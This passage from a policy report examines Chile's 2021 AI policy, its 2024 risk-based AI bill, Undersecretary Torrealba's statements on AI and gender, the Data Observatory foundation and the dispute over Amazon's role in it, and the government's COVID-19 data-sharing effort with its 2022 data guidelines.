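Radio Nuevo Mundo credited the 2021 policy with bringing Chile to its leading position in the Latin American AI index, where the country ranked first in 2023 and again in the 2025 edition. The ranking is weak evidence for the policy. The index is produced by CENIA, which is itself on the ministry's list of results, and having a national AI policy counts in a country's favour. Chile was also strong before the launch, ranking second in Latin America in 2020 in a different index by the consultancy Oxford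 Insights.

Several of Chile's weaknesses in the 2023 index correspond to promises from 2021. Chile had plenty of data but made little use of it. It lacked powerful computers of its own for AI, and produced few patents and little open-source software. Schools taught digital skills but not AI, two years after the government had promised to add it to the curriculum.

### From guidance to legislation

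The 2021 plan included a working group to classify AI applications by how critical they were and then choose between self-regulation and new laws. In May 2024, Boric's government sent Congress an AI bill, Boletín 16821-19. The bill classifies systems by risk, prohibits some uses and places duties on those responsible for high-risk systems. Its structure draws more on the European Union's AI Act than on the 2021 plan.

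The bill also departs from the earlier preference for flexible guidance. Supporters of the 2021 approach could reply that Chile had few AI developers and that early rules might have discouraged them. But the guidance was slow to arrive. In October 2021 the proposed supervisory institution was still a recommendation, and the science ministry was the only body responsible for it. By the end of 2025 the Chamber of Deputies had passed the bill and sent it to the Senate. Lincolao is now responsible for the policy.

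## Torrealba's statements on AI and the ministry's data projects

Only two public statements by Torrealba directly about AI have come to light, both from her time in office: one from June 2020 and one from the launch of the policy in October 2021. Both reached the press through the ministry, so press officers may have helped write them. Other statements may exist in speeches or interviews.

### Two statements on AI

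On 22 June 2020 the ministry announced a webinar on AI and gender for the following day, part of a series it ran while preparing the policy. In the notice, which Mediabanco published, Torrealba called it "imperative" that any advance take account of the diversity of Chile's population. She said that only 2 per cent of Chile's IT programmers were women, which increased the bias in the country's AI. She added that some face-recognition software had an error rate of 35 per cent for dark-skinned women because its developers had trained it mostly on images of adult men and light-skinned people.

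Torrealba may not have attended the webinar. The notice lists two speakers: María Paz Hermosilla, who sat on the expert committee for the AI policy, and Katherine Vergara of Ingeniosas, a programme that encourages girls to take up science and technology.

The point about images is the stronger of the two. The figure probably comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems. The worst had an error rate of 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women. The systems guessed people's gender from photographs rather than identifying them, so "face recognition" is a loose description. The link between women programmers and less biased AI is plausible but harder to show. A mixed team may notice such errors sooner, but it can still build a biased system from unbalanced data.

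Torrealba made the second statement, about data science and social gaps, at the launch. According to Semanario Local, she added that the policy aimed to find a common path towards "an ethical stance" and concrete actions, and so turn a dilemma into an opportunity for Chile. Radio Antillanca carried the same release, so its report is not independent confirmation.

Torrealba was concerned with fairness in both statements. She did not say what the ethical stance should be or which uses of AI the state should restrict. The only aspect of AI talent she discussed was the shortage of women programmers, and she did not mention cooperation on AI in Latin America.

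### The gender equality policy for science

Torrealba said more about women in science. In 2021 she presented a national gender equality policy for science, technology, knowledge and innovation with Mónica Zalaquett, the minister for women, and several other undersecretaries. The science ministry had led the work on the policy. Radio Sol does not list Couve among the presenters, so Torrealba was probably the ministry's senior representative at the presentation.

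Women made up 28 per cent of students in science and engineering degrees in 2020, and a technology industry association put their share of jobs in its sector at 5 per cent. The policy's action plan, "50/50 para el 2030", has more than 30 actions, including a research programme for young children, a leadership programme for women academics and a yearly report on gender gaps. It also set up three funds. The largest, of 10.5 billion pesos (about 14 million US dollars at the time), was for universities with plans to close their gender gaps in research. Another, of 2.25 billion pesos, was for joint research on gender, and the third, of 2.4 billion pesos, was for technology to reduce the effects of inequality.

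Torrealba said the work had taken 20 months and drawn on more than 1,800 people and institutions. She thought that, of all the changes Chilean science needed, this one would perhaps do the most for knowledge and competitiveness. She was speaking about science in general and did not mention AI.

She took up the subject again in her 2023 lecture at UNAB, where she argued for including women both as a matter of justice and because mixed teams did better work. The lecture was also about science in general. In El Sur's report, her closest remark to AI was that digital health was "revolutionising the world", which she said while describing UNAB's new research centres.

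### The Data Observatory and why it began with astronomy

The science ministry had several data projects. One was the Data Observatory, a non-profit foundation that the ministry set up with the economy ministry, Amazon Web Services (Amazon's cloud computing business) and Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, a private university.

The idea for the Data Observatory is older than the science ministry. Etcheverry (2023) gives the fullest history in *Complementa Informe, acompaña antecedentes y solicita audiencia*, a letter to the Comptroller General in which she was also defending her own conduct. In late 2016 the development agency CORFO began to study how Chile's economy could benefit from the large telescopes in the north of the country. Demián Arancibia, who later headed the science ministry's Future Team, ran the resulting programme on astronomical data. It surveyed about 3,000 specialists around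 the world, and some 400 replied. They saw better opportunities for Chile in computer science and statistics than in astronomy itself. The consultancy EY then concluded that astronomy was five to ten years ahead of other industries in analysing large datasets, and that its methods could be useful in farming, mining and climate research. *The Data Observatory, a vehicle to foster digital economy* (2020), a conference abstract, dates the plan for the foundation to this work in 2017.

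The economy ministry took over the project in 2018. In about 2019, the ministry's advisers Pertuzé, Etcheverry and colleagues argued in *Astronomía y transformación digital* that it should start with the telescopes. They expected Chile to have about 60 per cent of the world's astronomical observing capacity within a decade. One telescope then under construction, at what is now the Vera C. Rubin Observatory, would produce about 20 terabytes of data a day. Astronomical data were of very high quality and raised few legal problems, since most observatories make their data public after 18 months and none of it is personal.

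Astronomy was therefore a sensible place to start, but it gave the foundation little practice with privacy. Working on images of galaxies teaches people a lot about storage and pattern recognition, but not how to decide who may see a patient's records, which became a pressing question in Chile soon afterwards.

### Founders, board and money

On 7 January 2019 the economy ministry invited people and organisations from any country to apply to become founders. It received three proposals, from Amazon Web Services, Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez and the consultancy Deloitte. Officials found that Deloitte's did not meet the minimum requirements and accepted the other two. The Standard CIO's *AWS y Gobierno de Chile lanzan el proyecto Observatorio de Datos* (2019) reported in April that Teresa Carlson, an Amazon vice-president, would join the board with the university, economy minister José Ramón Valente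 and science minister Couve.

The founders signed the foundation's statutes on 21 November 2019. Seven weeks later they met at the ALMA radio observatory in the Atacama Desert to celebrate the foundation's "first year of operations", according to the observatory's *Data Observatory Members Celebrate First Year of Operations with visit to ALMA* (2020). They must have counted the year from the call for founders, because the foundation entered the civil registry only that month.

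In September 2020 the Comptroller General rejected the decree that approved the foundation, partly because the government had not shown that it held a proper public competition. The economy ministry confirmed the 2019 result by formal resolution in January 2021, and the founders rewrote the statutes to include a second call. The Comptroller cleared the new version in May. Only one group answered the second call, the Chilean Virtual Observatory at Universidad Técnica Federico Santa María. A panel from the two ministries turned the group down, citing doubts about its contribution and a poor fit with the foundation's strategy.

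The ministers of economy and science sit on the seven-member board by right, and a council of the foundation's main contributors elects the other five members. The founders promised contributions worth 15.2 billion pesos over five years, in money, goods or rights. ANID agreed in November 2021 to pay the state's share in five instalments. Ministerio de Ciencia's *Declara inhabilidad por los motivos que indica* (2023), a resolution on the board's membership, gives the state's share as 3.2 million pesos, or about 4,000 dollars. The figure is almost certainly in thousands, which would make it 3.2 billion pesos, about a fifth of the total.

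Torrealba had no known role in the foundation. CORFO and the economy ministry had designed it before she took office, and the founding documents assign the state's role to the two ministers. Her office's one formal link to it was a provision in the statutes that the undersecretary takes the science minister's place on the board when the minister cannot serve. There is no sign that Torrealba ever did so. The head of her department's Public Policy Division sat on the panel for the second call, but that does not show that Torrealba influenced the decision.

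The project is connected much more clearly to the AI policy through the people who wrote the policy. Arancibia, José Antonio Guridi and Natalia González worked together on the Data Observatory at the economy ministry and were on the team that checked the 2019 proposals. By about the middle of that year they were advisers to the science ministry, which later credited them as three of the six people who wrote the draft AI policy.

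### The dispute over Amazon

Etcheverry had worked for Amazon Web Services from January to June 2018. In March 2019, as an adviser to the economy minister, she was on the seven-person team that checked the proposals, including her former employer's. The Comptroller General received a complaint about this and asked the science ministry for an explanation in 2023, the year she became minister.

In her July 2023 reply, Etcheverry denied wrongdoing. She wrote that her job at Amazon had been to promote rules that would make cloud computing easier to use in Chile, especially in the public sector, and that she had no part in its later proposal. She also argued that the team had not chosen anyone. Under the call, officials would score the proposals only if there were more than three, so the team checked only whether each met the minimum requirements. The economy minister made the award. She added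 that she had no financial or personal interest in the foundation.

Her argument is strongest on favouritism. The team could accept every proposal that met the requirements, so Amazon did not need Deloitte to fail. But eliminating one of three applicants is still a decision, and the team also met the applicants to clear up questions about their proposals. It would have been more cautious for someone who had left one of the applicants nine months earlier to stay out of the process. It is unclear how the Comptroller ruled.

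The official reason for Etcheverry's withdrawal from the board was different. In its resolution of 17 May 2023, the Ministerio de Ciencia declared that she could not serve because she had signed the funding agreement as director of ANID, the body that monitors how the foundation spends the money. The resolution does not mention her job at Amazon. Gainza, the undersecretary, was next in line for the seat, but the ministry excluded her too because she had written or spoken against the foundation's role before taking office, in the online newspaper El Mostrador in 2020. The seat went to the environment minister. Torrealba had left government 14 months before the resolution, and neither it nor Etcheverry's reply mentions her.

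The foundation is still active in astronomy in 2026. It is a partner in ALeRCE, a Chilean platform that uses machine learning to classify objects that change or move in the night sky, and has helped fund it since 2020, according to Revista IDI's *A universe of data*. ALeRCE now receives alerts from the Rubin Observatory, according to its team's announcement, *Chile joins the Vera C. Rubin Observatory data stream*. This work is close to what the economy ministry's advisers had in mind in 2019. It is less clear how far the foundation has applied these methods to farming or mining.

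### COVID-19 data and the 2022 guidelines

In March 2020 the science minister, Couve, brought together officials and researchers to organise data on the COVID-19 epidemic and make them available for analysis. Members of the group described the work that December in *Una mirada a la cultura de datos en Chile* (Arancibia, Araos et al., 2020).

The health ministry was publishing its epidemiological reports as PDF files, which are hard to analyse by computer. In April the science ministry, with technical help from the Data Observatory, began to turn them into plain tables and put them on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. Anyone could report an error or propose a correction, and the site kept a record of every change. By December it held 72 datasets, covering cases, tests, hospital beds, air quality and people's movements.

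Getting the data was the difficult part. Only two departments of the health ministry could see sensitive personal data, and sharing was strictly limited even within the state. Telephone companies had data on people's movements but released them only in processed form and through one-off agreements. Arancibia and colleagues noticed a double standard in how people demanded health data from the state in as raw a form as possible, although the data were personal, but readily accepted processed data from companies. They admitted that the arrangement had been rushed, had no protocols and had depended on the goodwill of individuals.

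They proposed a permanent, integrated data system with a central organisation in charge. They also connected this to AI, noting that officials preparing Chile's policy had found that other countries' AI policies treated access to data as critical to progress, and some even treated data as a public good.

Several members of the group then joined a twelve-person advisory commission, which developed the proposal into guidelines for the ministry. *Datos de interés público* (Araos, Basso and colleagues, 2022) dealt mainly with data on nature and society, such as water, climate, disease and transport, and much less with personal data. It reported that more than two million people had used the COVID-19 database and that developers had built over 40 applications on it.

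The commission found that Chile's data were scattered across public bodies for historical reasons and not by design. Each body could largely decide for itself whether to grant a request for data, since the law's grounds for refusal were broad. The National Statistics Institute produced the official statistics but had no power to combine records from different parts of the state. After comparing six countries, the commission offered two ways forward:

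- **Decentralised:** Public bodies would keep their own data but follow common standards, which an existing or new institution would set. The transparency law would also cover data of public interest.
- **Centralised:** The statistics institute would become autonomous and collect data from across the state. Congress would have to loosen the rule on statistical secrecy, with safeguards for privacy.

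The commission did not choose between them. The first would be easier to start, but the pandemic had shown how badly Chile's public bodies shared data when nobody could require them to. The second would address that problem directly, though Araos and colleagues acknowledged that it would be very difficult politically. It would also put a lot of sensitive information in one place when Chile had no independent data protection agency.

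Couve wrote the foreword, which presents the guidelines as material for a wider discussion. Torrealba is listed after him, along with five other people, on a page of credits for coordination and editorial support. The ministry often listed the two of them by office, so that heading may not apply to them, and nothing else in the guidelines indicates what she contributed. The ministry published the guidelines in March 2022, the month she and Couve left office, leaving Boric's government to choose between the two options.
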